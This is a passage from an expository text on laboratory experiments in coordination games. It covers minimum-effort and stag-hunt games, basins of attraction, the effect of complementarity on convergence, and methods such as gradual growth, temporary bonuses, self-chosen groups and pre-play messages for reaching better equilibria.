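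Early play also affected the outcome more than the logit equilibrium allows, since that model has one equilibrium that players reach from any starting point. The three high-cost sessions with pairs ended at averages of 131, 112 and 135, and choices in the first three rounds had been more extreme in the session that ended lowest.

In the three-player median game, effort varied with its cost instead of staying at its initial level. Goeree and Holt suspect that effort stayed at its initial level in the 1991 experiment partly because players were penalized for any distance from the median, and the penalty rose more and more steeply with distance.

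The same calculation may explain why, as Marc Knez and Colin Camerer reported in 1994, coordination on minimum effort gets worse as groups grow, with the biggest drop between two players and three. They thought that a third player makes beliefs harder to form, since each person must consider what the others believe about each other. But at their cost of 0.5, adding a third player also raises cN from 1 to 1.5. Goeree and Holt's sessions support the explanation based on cN, because pairs did badly at a cost of 0.75 and groups of three did very well at 0.1.

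### Stag hunts and the size of the basin

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between stag, which pays well only if the other chooses it too, and hare, which is safer. The game has two equilibria, both choosing stag and both choosing hare, and the first is better. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants and 18 sets of conditions, and then ran a larger experiment of their own.

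The basin of attraction of stag is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. If it is above one half, stag is risk-dominant. In the pooled data, people chose stag more often when its basin was larger, and this relation was stronger in the eighth round than in the first. But risk dominance predicted individual cases poorly. Where the basin was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%, and in several sessions everyone chose stag although hare was risk-dominant. Part of this variation may come from how players were matched, since at a basin of 0.2, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

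One of the pooled experiments, by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck in 2001, kept the basin at 0.2 and varied how much a player lost by choosing wrongly. Groups of eight played one of three versions for 75 rounds with changing partners. Larger losses led players to choose the best response more often and to react more strongly to past play. Log-linear learning has the same property, because doubling every payoff difference is equivalent to halving the noise.

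The new experiment covered a wider range of basins. In its main version, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds, and never met the same partner twice. If both players chose stag, each got 90 points, and if both chose hare, each got 60. The payoffs for a mismatch varied across the games, half of which are in the table.

| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Basin of stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
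|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

In the fifth row, stag's share fell even though stag is risk-dominant there, contrary to the prediction of risk dominance. Stag also ended up less common than in the second row, where its basin of attraction is only 0.20.

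If players instead best-respond to what others chose last time, the prediction depends on where play starts. Stag should spread when the share choosing it exceeds one minus its basin, and shrink otherwise. In the third row, the threshold is 62%, and stag started at 47% and shrank, as predicted. The rule predicts the right direction in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three (the fourth, fifth and sixth rows), it predicts that stag, the better equilibrium, would spread, but stag shrank.

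These figures are averages over four sessions, which can hide large differences between them. In the game in the sixth row, two sessions with the same payoffs at the same university reached opposite conventions, with stag play climbing above 90% in one and falling below 20% in the other.

Playing sixteen games at once also made a difference. When other students played only the game in the third row, the frequency of stag rose to a high level over the 15 rounds, although hare is risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether complexity was the cause by giving players five choices in a single game. Players behaved much as they did in the simple version, so complexity of that kind doesn't seem to be the reason. Attitudes to risk don't seem to matter either. In another version, points counted as chances of winning a fixed prize, which gives players who care only about the prize no reason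 to avoid risk, and their choices were very similar.

Playing a sequence of games can lead to better outcomes than playing sixteen at once. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar stag hunts. When a convention emerged, it was to play the better equilibrium, as Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) had also found. Cooper and Van Huyck also used games in which the payoff depends on the lowest effort, the median effort or the effort at some other rank. Players responded less to which rank mattered when it changed at random between games than when it stayed fixed. People seem to carry over a principle from one game to another, and theories that treat each game separately cannot capture this.

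### Does stronger complementarity speed things up?

Milgrom and Roberts proved that every adaptive process converges in a game with complementarities and only one equilibrium. Their theorem doesn't cover games that fall just short of complementarity, or show how fast play converges. Chen and Gazzale studied both questions experimentally in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, using a game whose degree of complementarity they could adjust without moving its equilibrium.

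One player runs a business whose output harms the other. The producer names the subsidy per unit that the victim will receive, and the victim names the tax per unit that the producer will pay. The producer then chooses how much to make. Both players pay a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the subsidy and the tax, and the parameter β sets the size of the victim's penalty. The subsidy and the tax can each range from 0 to 40, and in the only equilibrium both are 16.

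The producer's best response is always to match the victim's price, so its slope is 1. With the numbers in the experiment, the slope of the victim's best response works out as

(β − 20)/(β + 40).

The two prices are therefore complements only if β is at least 20. Chen and Gazzale ran 27 sessions, each with 12 students playing 60 rounds with random rematching. The table covers the last 20 rounds of the sessions that differed only in β. Efficiency is the total gain from production minus the harm, as a share of the maximum possible.

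| β | Slope of the victim's best response | Producers within 1 of the equilibrium price | Victims within 1 of it | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 30% | 30% | 83% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% | 90% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 44% | 65% | 96% |

Many more players got close to the equilibrium in the games at or near the threshold than in the game far below it. Raising the parameter from 18 to the threshold of 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference. Chen and Gazzale conclude that a designer need not worry much about falling slightly short of complementarity.

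Best-response dynamics explains part of this. If both players best-respond to each other's last price, the slope of the victim's best response multiplies any error every two rounds. Errors then halve at β = 0, almost disappear at β = 18, vanish at β = 20 and shrink to a quarter at β = 40. Adding complementarity beyond the threshold should therefore slow convergence a little, for the same reason that a slope close to 1 slows it in file sharing. But at β = 0, the players converged much more slowly than best-response dynamics predicts. Best responses would cut an error to less than a hundredth within 14 rounds, whereas most of the real players were still some way from equilibrium after 40.

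Stronger complementarity may help play converge in the long run. Chen and Gazzale fitted a learning model to the data and used it to simulate 500 rounds. By the end, 93% of simulated victims were close to the equilibrium price at β = 40, compared with 83% at β = 20. This result depends on the model still describing how people play long after the point where the experiment stopped.

This game has only one equilibrium, so it can't show which one people would choose if there were several. For that, Chen and Gazzale cite a 1998 experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker on two competing firms. When best responses led to an equilibrium inside the range of choices, players reached it after a few rounds. In another version, the inside equilibrium was unstable and there were two more at the edges, but players didn't settle at any of the three. The slope test correctly rules out the unstable equilibrium,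 but it doesn't explain why players missed the other two.

### Moving a group to a better equilibrium

Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, attributes the poor performance of some firms to coordination failure, which a firm can overcome only if its parts change together. Experimenters have tried several ways to bring about such joint change.

#### Slow growth

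Groups that started large never coordinated well in minimum-effort experiments before Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. Weber started with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and added newcomers who knew the group's history. Some of the resulting large groups coordinated on high effort.

The group can grow without leaving the equilibrium because a newcomer who has seen everyone choose 7 expects 7, and the best response is then to choose 7 too. This is the same method as raising the reference amount in the file-sharing game in steps small enough to stay above the low equilibrium. But a group that has grown this way is as vulnerable to a single mistake as any other group of its size, and in many such groups effort eventually collapsed.

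#### Temporary bonuses

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, raised the reward for coordination in groups that were doing badly. Effort rose, though large increases in the reward worked no better than small ones. When the reward was later reduced, groups that had reached a higher effort mostly stayed there.

No single theory predicts all of this. In the minimum-effort game, a larger reward for the group's lowest effort doesn't change anyone's best response, so players who best respond to the last round should ignore it. The logit equilibrium predicts that effort will rise, but also that it will rise more when the reward is larger and fall again when the reward does. The change in reward may have prompted players to try higher effort at the same time, after which best responses were enough to keep them there.

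The groups in the 1990 experiment, by contrast, collapsed once effort was no longer free. Perhaps they had learned little from their good rounds. Choosing 7 involves no risk when effort is free, so it is no evidence that a person will choose 7 when effort has a cost. People who raise their effort while it still costs something give the others a better reason to trust them. The size of those groups can't have helped either.

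#### Choosing one's group

An organiser can sort people by contribution, as in the experiments by Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues, but people can also sort themselves. The experiment in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* let players leave a minimum-effort group or merge it with another, and made larger groups more productive to encourage merging. Large groups with high effort came to dominate in most communities. They grew from small groups that set a norm of maximum effort and didn't overreact when a member fell short of it. Players who were doubtful at first eventually joined in, and a restart sped up the process.

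Players who choose their own groups do not always reach the best equilibrium. In games where one member's low effort could reduce everyone's payoff, self-chosen groups have failed in the same way as assigned ones. Most players did reach the best equilibrium when the outcome depended less on any one person, as under a median rule.

#### Talking first

When one player in a stag hunt could send a written signal before choosing, pairs reached the better equilibrium at a high rate, and it made little difference how strongly risk dominance favoured hare. Without a signal, pairs generally settled on hare. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that messages help, because a player who intends to choose hare may still gain if the other chooses stag, and so would promise stag regardless. People were more trusting and more trustworthy than one would expect from this argument.

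Signals had much less effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Senders usually announced that they would cooperate, but then both players defected.
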